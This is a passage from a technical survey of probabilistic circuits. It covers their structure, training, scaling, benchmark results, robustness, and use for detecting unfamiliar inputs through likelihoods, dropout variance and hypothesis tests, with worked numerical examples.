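With thousands of columns, chance correlations make it hard to find independent groups. Among 4,096 independent columns, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would link each one to about 205 others, leaving them all in one group. A stricter test avoids this but misses weak dependence.

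Peharz and colleagues avoid the tests by choosing the splits at random. Their RAT-SPN (random tensorized SPN) divides the variables into two random halves, divides each half again, and continues to a chosen depth. It repeats this process several times, each time starting from the full set of variables. Each of the smallest groups gets a set of leaf distributions, and each larger group gets a set of sum nodes. Wherever a group splits in two, the circuit multiplies every node of one half by every node of the other, and all these products feed every sum node of the group. The resulting circuit is always smooth and decomposable, but with several repetitions it is not structured-decomposable, because the root combines different splits of the same variables.

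Peharz and colleagues' experiments on circuit size used depths of up to 4 and as many as 40 leaf distributions per group. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, a depth of 4 would give groups of 256 coordinates. Each leaf distribution treats the coordinates in its group as independent, so within one repetition, the mutual information between two halves of a group could be at most ln 40 ≈ 3.7 nats.

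A hidden Chow–Liu tree takes its splits from the data without clustering any rows. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, describe the construction. One first estimates the mutual information between every pair of variables and connects the variables into the tree with the largest total. One then replaces each variable Xⱼ in the tree with a hidden variable Zⱼ that has h possible states, and attaches Xⱼ to Zⱼ. The density is

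p(x) = Σ p(z_root) · Π p(zⱼ | z_parent(j)) · Π p(xⱼ | zⱼ),

where the sum runs over all joint states of the hidden variables, the first product over every hidden variable except the root, and the second over all variables.

With d variables there are hᵈ joint states, but the circuit sums out one hidden variable at a time, which takes about h² operations per connection in the tree. The weights of its sum nodes are the probabilities p(zⱼ | z_parent(j)). All products follow the same tree, so the circuit is structured-decomposable. A hidden Markov model is the special case in which the tree is a chain.

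The accuracy of the pairwise dependence estimates limits how good the tree can be. In the earlier example of an activation with 64 high-variance directions, the typical correlation between two coordinates is only about 0.03. With 2,000 examples, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.02, so the choice of tree would partly reflect noise.

### Fitting the parameters

Expectation-maximization (EM) treats the hidden choice at each sum node as missing data. Each round first uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each training example came through each child of each sum node, which takes one backward pass through the circuit. It then averages these probabilities over the examples and sets each sum node's weights in proportion to the averages. It also refits each leaf, weighting each example by the probability that it came through that leaf.

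The two-variable circuit from earlier, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, can be trained on data in which (1, 1) and (0, 0) each occur half the time. The first component has probability 0.947 of having produced (1, 1) and 0.051 of having produced (0, 0), so its new weight is the average, 0.499. In both of its leaves, the probability of a 1 becomes 0.947 / (0.947 + 0.051) ≈ 0.949. In both of the second component's leaves, it becomes 0.053. This round lowers the average NLL from 1.11 to 0.80, and the lowest possible value is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It also increases how far the NLL of (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, is above that of (0, 0), from 0.37 to 2.2.

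A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the training data, but EM can settle on a solution far from the best. Each round requires a pass over the whole dataset, which is slow for large datasets. Gradient descent can instead update the parameters after each small batch. RAT-SPN uses Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, and passes unrestricted numbers through a softmax so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.

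*Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (Liu and Van den Broeck, 2025) shows that gradient descent and EM are closely related. At each step, both maximize a linear approximation of the log-likelihood around the current parameters, minus a penalty for moving away from them. Gradient descent penalizes the squared change in the parameters, while EM penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new joint distributions over the data and the hidden choices.

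A small batch may leave out much of the data, so Liu and Van den Broeck strengthen EM's penalty for batches. The new weight of child c at sum node n is then proportional to

T(n) · w + α · F(n, c),

where w is the old weight, α is the learning rate, T(n) is the probability that a sample drawn from the circuit passes through n, and F(n, c) is the average probability that an example in the batch came through n and c. A node therefore changes most when the batch uses it more than the circuit would predict. In their example, a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians receives one data point near the first. The node for the first Gaussian gets an effective learning rate about 5,000 times that of the node for the second. On ImageNet32, a set of 32×32 photographs, this method converged faster than earlier EM and gradient methods and reached a higher likelihood.

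*SymCircuit* (2026) reports that the method, now known as Anemone, converged eight times faster than Adam, but that using it for leaves lowered the log-likelihood from −5.37 to −25.30 nats early in training. The sum weights were still uniform then, so the update moved the leaves towards the same batch averages. SymCircuit therefore trains the sum weights with Anemone and the leaves with Adam.

Shao and Liu prove that if all the children of a sum node start with equal weights and identical parameters, neither EM nor gradient descent can make them differ in exact arithmetic, because each child receives an equal share of every example. The mixture then never represents any dependence, so training has to start from unequal values, usually random ones.

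Random starting values don't ensure that training uses all the hidden states. Shao and Liu trained hidden Chow–Liu trees on 16×16 crops of ImageNet32 images, each with 768 variables, and varied the number of states from 16 to 2,048. Each doubling raises the limit on the mutual information across a split by one bit (0.69 nats), but the mutual information the circuits represented rose by only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, the circuits represented an average of 3.62 bits, far below the limit of 11. A neural network's lower-bound estimates of the mutual information in the data averaged 8.37 bits. The circuits could have represented much more dependence than they learned, so the poor fit across these splits was mainly a failure of training.

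Adding states also brings diminishing returns. Going from 16 to 32 states raised the log-likelihood by 97 nats per crop, but going from 512 to 1,024 raised it by only 13. A better tree and better starting values added about 12 nats, almost as much as that last doubling. To choose starting values, Shao and Liu trained each candidate for two passes through the data and looked for one in which each image was already associated mainly with a few hidden states, and different images with different states. In one comparison of 19 candidates, the one chosen this way finished 1.3 nats below the best, while the one with the highest early likelihood finished 5.9 nats below.

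### Making large circuits practical

Early circuit software handled nodes one by one, which made poor use of a graphics processor (GPU). *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes einsum networks as merging sums and products into a single tensor operation. The software stores all nodes with the same scope as one vector, so a whole layer of sum nodes becomes multiplication by a weight matrix. PyJuice, introduced in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024), also works on blocks of nodes and supports both training and inference. Such software speeds up computation without changing the distribution a given circuit represents.

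The number of weights also depends on how products combine their children. Suppose two groups of variables have 1,000 nodes each. Multiplying every node in one group by every node in the other gives a million products, and connecting these to 1,000 sum nodes takes a billion weights. If each node is instead multiplied only by its counterpart in the other group, there are 1,000 products and a million weights. This restricts which distributions the circuit can represent, but recent circuits mostly use it, as Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*.

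Latent variable distillation changes only a circuit's starting probabilities. Shao and Liu's version trains a neural image model as a teacher, extracts its features and clusters them into h groups. It then treats each group as a hidden state and estimates those probabilities by counting. Ordinary training continues from there. In their comparison, distillation beat equal starting weights in the four largest of seven circuits, by at most 2.6 nats per crop. Initializing with a fixed recipe of random noise, which needs no teacher, beat distillation at five of the seven sizes.

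Monarch matrices replace the full weight matrices in the sum layers. A layer that connects h nodes to h sum nodes normally needs h² weights. Zhang and colleagues instead arrange the h values in a square grid and mix them along one direction, then the other. Every input can still affect every output, but the number of multiplications falls from h² to about 2h^(3/2), which for h = 262,144 is a drop from 69 billion to about 270 million. The estimated GPU memory for training falls from 288 to 65 gigabytes. Both steps are ordinary layers of sum nodes, so the circuit remains smooth and decomposable and inference remains exact.

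The idea came from multiplying two compatible circuits, which produces sum layers of this form with the same small matrices repeated many times. Zhang and colleagues let the copies differ, which makes the layer more flexible. They also found it useful to initialize a large circuit by multiplying small trained ones. At the same h, a full matrix fits the data better, but the difference shrinks as h grows, and Monarch layers allow a much larger h for the same computation.

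### Image and text benchmarks

On images, researchers report the average NLL in bits per dimension. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly gives 8 for images with 256 levels per value. An ImageNet32 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet64 image has 12,288. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues, Shao and Liu, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025). Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and their scores are upper bounds or estimates of the NLL. An asterisk marks scores on a smoother version of ImageNet32 that is easier to model.

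| Model | Kind | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPC, whole images | Circuit | 5.08 | 5.05 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree, 16×16 patches | Circuit | 4.64 | – |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree with Monarch layers, 8×8 patches | Circuit | 4.62 | 4.33 |
| Glow | Flow | 4.09 | 3.81 |
| Flow Matching | Flow | 3.53* | 3.31 |
| VDM | Diffusion | 3.72 | 3.40 |
| W-PCDM | Diffusion | 3.32* | 2.95 |
| Shen and colleagues | Diffusion | 3.01* | 2.91 |

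On ImageNet64, the best circuit is 0.5 bits per dimension behind Glow, a flow from 2018, about 1.0 behind Flow Matching and 1.4 behind the best diffusion model. Flows have improved since Flow Matching. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports competitive results on images up to 256×256 pixels with a flow trained on likelihood, so the gap to the best current flow may be wider.

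The gap on ImageNet32 is less clear. The best circuit is 0.9 bits per dimension behind VDM and 1.6 behind the model of Shen and colleagues. But that model's score of 3.01 depends on a new bound as well as on the smoother images. With the standard bound, the same kind of model scores 3.53. The circuits' scores are exact, so they don't depend on the choice of bound.

Some published circuit scores look much better than those in the table. Zhang and colleagues also report 4.01 on ImageNet32, which appears better than Glow's score, but they computed it after a colour conversion that discards some of the information in the image. They give this score for comparison with earlier circuits that used the same conversion, and it is not comparable with the scores of flows and diffusion models.

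The two best circuits also model each image as independent patches, so they cover only 192 or 768 variables at a time. The QPC covers all 3,072 and fits considerably worse, although differences in structure and training may explain part of the gap.

A gap of 0.9 bits per dimension is about 1,900 nats per ImageNet32 image. This alone doesn't show that a circuit would be a poor anomaly detector, because the gap affects how inputs are ranked only if it varies from one input to another. An average score doesn't measure that variation.

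Circuits compare better with other models on short pieces of text. The Text8 benchmark is English text with only lower-case letters and spaces. Models are scored in bits per character on pieces of 256 characters, and lower scores are better. Zhang and colleagues used Monarch layers to enlarge a hidden Markov model from 32,768 to 524,288 states, which lowered its score from 1.69 to 1.57. The two flows in their comparison scored 1.88 and 1.80. One diffusion model scored at most 1.61 and another at most 1.47.

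The gap is larger on the One Billion Word benchmark, where the model predicts tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. Monarch layers lowered it from 321 to 190, but the better diffusion model scored at most 40, which is at least 2.2 bits per token better.

### Continuous vectors

Unlike activations, the pixels and tokens in these benchmarks are discrete. The image circuits use leaves that store a separate probability for each possible value (512 values in Shao and Liu's leaves). Such a leaf can match any distribution of a single pixel value, whereas a Gaussian leaf for a continuous coordinate has a fixed shape.

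The five standard tabular datasets for comparing continuous density models have 6, 8, 21, 43 and 63 variables. Experiments on new circuit methods often use even fewer. The tests of Voronoi circuits and those in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* use synthetic continuous data with only two or three variables. A good fit on so few variables doesn't show that the same method would work on thousands of interdependent ones.

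Peharz and colleagues trained RAT-SPN on inputs closer in size to an activation, using Gaussian leaves and the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST. They mainly aimed to classify inputs rather than model their density. They also fixed every leaf's standard deviation at 1, because learning the standard deviations along with the means gave worse results.

Fixing a leaf's standard deviation can make a density score insensitive to unusual values. Suppose a coordinate has a true standard deviation of 0.1. A value five standard deviations from the mean should have an NLL 12.5 nats above that of the mean, but a leaf with a standard deviation of 1 adds only 0.125. This leaf also raises the average NLL by 1.8 nats compared with a leaf that has the true standard deviation, or about 7,400 nats over 4,096 such coordinates. Rescaling every coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 would fix this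 example, but would not help if the data form clusters much narrower than their overall spread.

The image benchmarks show that circuits can learn useful dependencies among hundreds of discrete variables, but none of the results above establishes that a circuit can closely fit continuous vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One could apply the same methods to activations by dividing each coordinate into bins, but a collection of labelled prompts is usually far smaller than ImageNet32, which has more than a million training images.

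### Overfitting and small perturbations

A hidden Chow–Liu tree with 512 states and 4,096 variables has about 1.07 billion sum weights. A set of 2,000 activations contains only 8.2 million numbers, so such a circuit could easily memorize its training data. With Gaussian leaves, the training likelihood has no upper limit, because one component of a mixture can centre on a single example and shrink its standard deviations towards zero while the other components cover the rest. An overfitted circuit gives new normal inputs a higher NLL than its training examples, so a threshold set on the training examples would cause too many false alarms.

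Several methods reduce overfitting. The simplest is to set a minimum standard deviation for the leaves. Peharz and colleagues adapted dropout, which randomly disables parts of a neural network during training. Their version treats randomly chosen variables as missing by setting their leaves to 1, and randomly removes children from the sum nodes. Sharpness-aware training favours parameters around which the likelihood changes slowly, since these tend to work better on new data.

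Small changes to an input can also change its density a lot. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) presents a way to make a trained circuit less sensitive without using any data. The method searches for new parameters that give a high average log-likelihood under the worst distribution within a set distance of the original circuit's distribution. This distance is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount one must move samples from one distribution to turn it into the other. For binary data, the amount is the number of flipped bits.

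Computing the Wasserstein distance is #P-hard even for products of independent variables, so PeTeR uses an upper bound computed node by node through the circuit. At the leaves, the bound is the ordinary Wasserstein distance. At a product node, it is the sum of the children's bounds. At a sum node, it is the smallest total distance that can be achieved by matching the weighted children of one circuit with those of the other. The bound requires structured decomposability, which rules out a RAT-SPN with several random splits.

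PeTeR starts with two copies of the trained circuit. It changes one copy, the adversary, to produce samples that have a low likelihood under the other, with a penalty if the adversary moves too far from the original. It changes the other copy to give those samples a higher likelihood. The two updates alternate until they converge.

Ciotinga and colleagues tested PeTeR on seven binary datasets with 16 to 1,000 variables. The table gives the average NLL for three of them, before and after PeTeR, when three bits of each test example are flipped. The adversarial flips are those that most reduce the original circuit's likelihood.

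| Dataset | No flips | Random flips | Adversarial flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 14.5 → 16.2 | 26.3 → 23.3 | 38.8 → 26.7 |
| DNA | 80.0 → 82.6 | 90.3 → 88.1 | 102.9 → 90.7 |
| Netflix | 57.6 → 58.1 | 59.6 → 59.7 | 67.1 → 65.1 |

PeTeR improved on the original circuit in all 21 adversarial tests and 15 of the 21 random ones, which covered seven datasets with one, three or five flips, but it always fitted the unchanged data slightly or moderately worse. Ciotinga and colleagues also compared PeTeR with a method that trains a robust circuit from the data. PeTeR had the better likelihood in 19 of 21 comparisons on unchanged data, but in only 10 of 21 on adversarial data.

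This robustness can be a disadvantage for anomaly detection. On the Plants data, three random flips raised the average NLL by 11.8 nats before PeTeR and by only 7.2 after it. The smaller increase helps if the flips are harmless noise, but it makes them harder to detect if they are the anomaly. Ciotinga and colleagues measured likelihood, not detection, and tested only binary data. The method also allows Gaussian leaves, but they did not test it on continuous vectors such as activations.

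## Image experiments on whether circuits recognize unfamiliar data

When Ventola and colleagues tested circuits on photographs in 2023, the circuits failed to recognize unfamiliar data. Circuit researchers had long assumed that exact likelihoods would let a circuit do this, and experiments that Peharz and colleagues published in 2018 seemed to confirm it. However, the two groups used different scores and trained their circuits for different purposes.

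### Outliers among handwritten digits

Peharz and colleagues built their RAT-SPNs as classifiers. Each circuit has one root per class, and the root for class c gives p(x | c), the density of image x among images of that class. Averaging the roots with equal weights gives p(x), the density of the image whatever its class. The training loss combines classification with density estimation:

λ · CE + (1 − λ) · NLL / d.

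CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p(correct class | x). NLL is the average negative log-density of an image under the root for its own class, and d is the number of pixels. With λ = 1, training optimizes only classification, and Peharz and colleagues warn that we then can't expect p(x) to be faithful to the data.

For the outlier tests, they took their best classifier and trained it for 20 more passes through the data with λ = 0.2. This setting gives the NLL four times the weight of the cross-entropy, but the NLL is also divided by d = 784, so one nat of cross-entropy still counts as much as 196 nats of NLL. The resulting circuit classified 97.58% of MNIST digits correctly, slightly less than their best classifier.

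The first test was a visual inspection of digit images. The researchers used a histogram of log-likelihoods to choose two cutoffs, −2,000 and −850, which marked off roughly the 5% least likely and 5% most likely test images. In each group, they looked at the first ten images the circuit had classified correctly and the first ten it had misclassified. The unlikely digits were strangely drawn, and the researchers could not read two of them. The likely but misclassified digits tended to be ambiguous, such as a 2 that resembled a 7. For a second circuit, trained on clothing images, the unlikely images had low contrast and filled the whole frame.

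The fixed leaf standard deviation of 1 makes the score close to a measure of distance. Multiplied out, such a circuit is a mixture of Gaussians of equal width, so

−log p(x) ≥ 720 + ½ · (squared distance from x to the nearest centre).

An image therefore scores as unfamiliar if its pixel values are far from those of every centre. This is a reasonable way to find a badly drawn digit, but it gives little information about what an image depicts.

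In the second test, Peharz and colleagues gave the MNIST circuit greyscale 28×28 versions of the SVHN house numbers and handwritten digits from SEMEION. The histograms of log-likelihood clearly separated the MNIST test digits from both. To check that the signal did not come merely from averaging a classifier's outputs, they did the same calculation on an ordinary neural network and called the result a "mock-likelihood". The mock-likelihood histograms overlapped heavily, so the circuit's signal depended at least partly on its being a density model.

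The paper concludes that RAT-SPNs have well-calibrated uncertainty over their inputs and naturally detect outliers, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. It compares histograms but reports no false-positive rate or AUROC. The house-number photographs are also an easy case because, unlike MNIST images, they aren't mostly black. A harder test would have been to show digits to the circuit trained on clothing, the pairing on which flows and other deep models failed. Another problem is that the SEMEION images are handwritten digits too, so the circuit was reacting to how they were scanned or prepared.

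Separated histograms also don't establish calibration, meaning that the circuit's stated probabilities are right. ICLR Blogposts describes a direct check, which is to compute the circuit's conditional cumulative probability of the observed value for each held-out example. If the circuit is calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of the observed values should fall below the circuit's 10% point. The article also notes that fitting the joint density well does not guarantee calibrated conditionals.

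### House numbers against photographs

Ventola and colleagues trained RAT-SPNs to classify house-number images from SVHN, each with 3,072 colour values. Their circuits combined five random hierarchies of splits. Each hierarchy ended in 32 groups of 96 values, with 20 leaf distributions per group. The team then scored unseen SVHN images and images of objects and scenes from CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN.

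Their score was the entropy of the predicted class,

H(x) = −Σ p(c | x) · log p(c | x),

where the sum runs over the ten digits. It is 0 if the circuit puts all its probability on one digit and log 10 ≈ 2.3 if it gives all ten the same probability. A detector built on this score flags an image if H(x) exceeds a threshold. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, it flagged only 24% of LSUN. The circuit was assigning confident digit labels to three quarters of a collection that isn't about digits at all.

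Lowering the threshold to 0.05 caught 78% of the LSUN images but also rejected 29% of the house numbers. Joining these two operating points with straight lines gives a rough AUROC of 0.76, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But a user who can tolerate only a few false alarms would miss most of the unfamiliar images.

### Why both results can hold

The class probabilities depend only on the ratios between the class densities:

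p(c | x) = p(x | c) · p(c) / Σ p(x | k) · p(k).

Dividing every p(x | k) by a billion leaves the class probabilities p(k | x) unchanged, so an image can be extremely unlikely under every class and still get a confident label.

Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian densities with standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 1. The input x = 20 is 19 standard deviations from the nearer centre, and its NLL is about 180 nats higher than at that centre, so any sensible likelihood threshold would flag it. But the second class is e^19.5 times as likely as the first, so the class entropy is almost zero. The input x = 0.5 is ordinary, but the two classes are equally likely there, so the entropy is at its maximum.

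So the 24% figure refutes the broader expectation that a model with exact inference will not be overconfident, but it does not refute the 2018 histograms. The training also differed. It used λ = 1, the value Peharz and colleagues had warned about, and Ventola and colleagues limit the finding to the "discriminative setting" in their conference slides.

The experiments did not include the obvious test of training a circuit on house numbers with λ well below 1 and scoring the same photographs by p(x). This test might well have succeeded, since the likelihood paradox did not appear in a flow trained on house numbers.

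### Dropout at the sum nodes

Ventola and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to ordinary circuits treating their parameters as known, although the training data leave those parameters uncertain. This is called epistemic uncertainty. A common way to estimate it in neural networks is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times, removes random connections on each pass, and uses the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty.

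The equivalent for a circuit is to drop children of sum nodes at random, keeping each child with probability q (the keep probability) on each pass. Tractable dropout inference (TDI) computes the mean and variance of the output over all such random passes in a single pass. To do this, it calculates a mean and variance for every node, plus covariances where nodes share descendants.

With dropout, the value of a sum node is

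S = δ₁w₁N₁ + … + δₖwₖNₖ,

where each δᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, independently of everything else. Its mean is E[S] = q · Σ wᵢE[Nᵢ]. For the variance, take one term first. Since δ² = δ, the mean of (δN)² is q · (Var[N] + E[N]²). Subtracting the square of the mean, q²E[N]², leaves

Var[δN] = q · (Var[N] + (1 − q) · E[N]²).

The first part is uncertainty that comes up from below, and the second is new uncertainty from the dropping of this child. Adding the terms gives

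Var[S] = q · Σ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + (1 − q) · E[Nᵢ]²) + q² · Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ],

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different children.

Product nodes are simpler. Decomposability ensures that the children of a product share no nodes, so their dropout choices are independent. The mean of the product is the product of the means, and

Var[P] = Π (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Π E[Nᵢ]².

A leaf has no connections to drop, so its mean is its usual density and its variance is zero. One can instead set a positive variance to express prior doubt about a variable, such as a reading from an unreliable sensor. Sampled dropout has no comparable way to include this knowledge.

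For example, in the two-variable circuit from earlier, the input (1, 1) gives weighted products of 0.432 and 0.024, neither of which has any variance of its own. With a keep probability of 0.9, the mean at the root is 0.9 · 0.456 ≈ 0.410. The variance is 0.9 · 0.1 · (0.432² + 0.024²) ≈ 0.0168, so the standard deviation is 0.130. Listing the possible passes gives the same mean and variance, since the root is 0.456 with probability 0.81, 0.432 and 0.024 with probability 0.09 each, and 0 with probability 0.01.

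These numbers are not an anomaly score on their own, because the standard deviation is smaller at (0, 1), the least probable input, than at (1, 1), the most probable. At (0, 1), the mean is 0.130 and the standard deviation is 0.032. The standard deviation is also smaller as a share of the mean, at 25% compared with 32% at (1, 1). Dropout variance at a single sum node depends on how heavily the output relies on one child, and at (1, 1) the output relies almost entirely on the first child.

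The mean adds no information either, since here it is always 0.9 times the ordinary density. It also adds none in a RAT-SPN whose splits all go to the same depth. Every product of leaves then passes through the same number of sum nodes, so dropout multiplies the mean density of every image by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. This may partly explain why *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found almost no difference between TDI and plain likelihood in a 2026 retest on batches of inputs.

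### Shared nodes and covariance

If two children of a sum node share a descendant, dropout below that descendant changes both children together, so the formula for Var[S] needs their covariance. The covariance of two sum nodes is a weighted sum of the covariances between their children, but there is no general formula for two product nodes. Ventola and colleagues give three ways around the problem.

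The first is to exploit the structure. In a tree no node has two parents, so the covariances between siblings are zero. In a RAT-SPN, the two children L and R of a product come from separate halves of the variables, so they are independent. The covariance of L · R and L′ · R′ is therefore

Cov[L, L′] · E[R] · E[R′] + Cov[R, R′] · E[L] · E[L′] + Cov[L, L′] · Cov[R, R′],

which one can compute from the layer below. The second option works for any structure but gives only a range, because a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations in size.

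The third option, "copy-paste", treats each use of a shared node as a separate copy, which in practice means setting the covariances to zero. It is the fastest option, taking time proportional to the size of the circuit, while tracking all pairs can take time quadratic in the number of children. But dropping the covariances changes the computed variance. For example, if a sum node gives weights of 0.5 to two products, and both contain the same node, with mean 1 and variance 0.1, and no other source of variation, then with q = 0.9 the true variance of the sum is 0.1305, of which the covariance contributes 0.0405. Without the covariance, the standard deviation is 0.30 instead of 0.36.

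### From densities to class probabilities

Classification requires one more step, because a class probability is a ratio A/B, where A = p(x | c) · p(c) and B is the sum of such terms over all classes. Dropout makes both uncertain, and the mean of a ratio has no simple exact formula. TDI therefore expands the ratio in a Taylor series and keeps the terms up to second order. With m for the mean of A and n for the mean of B, this gives

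mean of A/B ≈ m/n − Cov[A, B]/n² + Var[B] · m/n³.

A similar formula gives the variance. This step is approximate even if every mean, variance and covariance inside the circuit is exact.

The formula also shows how dropout can raise the entropy. Take two classes whose densities vary independently, each with a variance equal to v times its squared mean. If the first class has probability r without dropout, the approximation changes it to

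r − v · r · (1 − r) · (2r − 1).

The noise moves both class probabilities towards one half. With v = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.893 and the other class's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.107.

A Taylor approximation is reliable only if the noise is small relative to the mean, which may not be true in a deep circuit. If one child supplies almost all of a sum node's value, dropout at that node multiplies the ratio E[S²]/E[S]² by 1/q, and product nodes multiply the ratios of their children. In the SVHN circuits, each product of leaves passes through 31 sum nodes. With q = 0.9, the ratio can reach 0.9⁻³¹ ≈ 26, so v ≈ 25. The formula above would then turn a probability of 0.9 into about −0.9.

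The real situation is better than this for two reasons. Sum nodes that spread their value over many children produce less noise. The ten class roots of a RAT-SPN also share all their lower nodes, so much of the noise is common to A and B and cancels in the ratio. Setting covariances to zero ignores this cancellation. Ventola and colleagues acknowledge that their simple formula does not fully account for the dependence between A and B, and they derive a longer expansion that treats the class densities separately.

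### What dropout changed

In the SVHN experiment, Ventola and colleagues compared TDI against 100 sampled dropout passes and two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and LeNet, a small convolutional network. They measured the percentage of unfamiliar images flagged at each entropy threshold and computed the area under the resulting curve, where the maximum area is 100.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
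|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with TDI | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 sampled passes | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| MLP | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| MLP with sampled dropout | 80.8 | 95.9 | 80.5 |
| LeNet | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| LeNet with sampled dropout | 43.4 | 92.9 | 29.5 |

TDI more than doubled the area on all three collections and came within about four points of sampling, using one pass instead of 100. Sampling doesn't rely on the Taylor step, so the agreement is some evidence that the step is sound. An MLP without dropout flagged far more unfamiliar images than a plain circuit did. With dropout, it beat the circuit with TDI on CIFAR-100 and CINIC and nearly tied on LSUN. The table gives no evidence that a circuit's probabilistic structure made its class predictions more cautious.

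The curve leaves out the house numbers, so the area under it is not an AUROC. A detector that flagged every image at every threshold would score 100. Raising all entropies increases the area even if familiar and unfamiliar images stay in the same order, which could account for part of the doubling.

The error rates at particular thresholds are better evidence because they cover both kinds of mistake. With TDI and a threshold of 0.6, the detector rejected 13.2% of the house numbers and accepted 10.2% of LSUN. The plain circuit, with a threshold of 0.05, rejected 28.7% and accepted 21.8%. TDI made fewer errors of both kinds, which rescaling the entropies alone cannot achieve. By the same straight-line estimate as before, its AUROC is about 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the plain circuit. The improvement is real but much smaller than "more than doubled" might suggest.

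### Rotated digits and corrupted photographs

Ventola and colleagues also studied data that becomes unfamiliar gradually. They trained a circuit on upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by 0 to 90 degrees, in steps of 5. With TDI, average entropy began to rise at smaller angles and rose further than without it, while accuracy was the same. But entropy stayed low (their plot extends only to about 0.2, and the maximum is 2.3), so the circuit remained confident about most of the digits it misclassified.

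They also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the house numbers, each at five levels of severity. The entropy with TDI rose as elastic distortion, simulated frost, Gaussian noise or brightness changes became more severe. TDI also kept accuracy higher under distortion and noise. Zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression raised the entropy little, but the circuit still classified those images almost as well as clean ones. The small increase is therefore appropriate for deciding whether to trust a label, but not for detecting that a camera has changed.

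### Choices that remain

The training data do not determine TDI's dropout rate. Ventola and colleagues used 0.2 for MNIST and 0.1 for SVHN. They report that a low rate seems to be enough, but they list its influence as a question for future work in their slides. The choice matters more in a deeper circuit. With 31 sum nodes involved, every connection along a given product of leaves is kept in 3.8% of passes at a rate of 0.1, but in only 0.1% at a rate of 0.2.

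Ventola and colleagues measured uncertainty by class entropy, which they concede may not be the best measure. It requires labelled classes, so it cannot be applied directly to a circuit fitted to unlabelled vectors. The variance of the density can be computed without labels, but their experiments did not use it to detect unfamiliar inputs, and they leave density estimation to future work.

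## Hypothesis tests computed from a trained circuit

A detector needs a threshold, which all the scores so far have set using held-out data or samples. A hypothesis test derives the threshold from an assumption about where the input came from, called the null hypothesis. For a circuit, the natural null hypothesis is that the input follows the circuit's distribution. A test at level 5% rejects this hypothesis at most 5% of the time when it is true. In 2026, two research groups proposed computing such tests from a trained circuit, using values from nodes throughout the graph, not only the root.

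### A p-value for one input

A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose a higher NLL counts as more extreme. In the two-variable circuit, (0, 1) has the highest NLL and a probability of 0.144, so its p-value is 0.144. The p-value of (1, 0) is 0.144 + 0.164 = 0.308. No input has a p-value below 0.05, so a test at the 5% level would never reject the null hypothesis.

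With many variables, this p-value is the total probability of all inputs whose NLL is at least as high. Those inputs seldom form a box, so the cumulative circuits of Broadrick and colleagues cannot compute the total. In *Membership Circuits*, Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues instead compute p-values at individual nodes and combine them from the leaves upwards into one p-value at the root, which tests whether a single input belongs to the circuit's distribution. They describe the computation as exact and efficient, with a formal guarantee, and evaluate it for OOD detection. The work appeared at a workshop on hypothesis testing on 11 July 2026, according to the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML (2026).

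P-values are easy to compute at the leaves. Under a Gaussian leaf, a value three standard deviations from the mean has a two-sided p-value of 0.0027. Combining p-values is harder because their product can be small even for an ordinary input. For example, ten independent p-values of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001. Fisher's method corrects for this by computing the probability that a product of that many independent p-values would be at least as small. For two p-values with product t, this probability is t(1 − ln t), and for the ten values of 0.5 it is 0.84. The method is valid at a product node because the node's children are independent under its distribution.

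At a sum node, a weighted average of the children's p-values can give too many false positives. With two well-separated components of equal weight, an input from one has a p-value near zero under the other, so the average is about half the p-value under its own component. The average therefore falls below 0.05 for 10% of inputs, twice the intended rate. Using the largest of the children's p-values avoids this, because it can fall below 0.05 only if the p-value under the input's own component does, which happens at most 5% of the time.

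Fisher's method at product nodes and the maximum at sum nodes are therefore enough for a guarantee, by the same kind of induction that proves normalization. Wittelsbach and colleagues may use a different rule, but this one shows how such a test can work. An example is the point (3, −1) under the earlier mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred on (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each coordinate is only one standard deviation from the mean of one component, so neither looks unusual alone. But under either component, one coordinate is one standard deviation from its mean and the other is three. Their p-values of 0.317 and 0.0027 combine to 0.007, so the test rejects the point at the 1% level. Taking the maximum tends to make p-values too large where components overlap, so the test may miss anomalies there.

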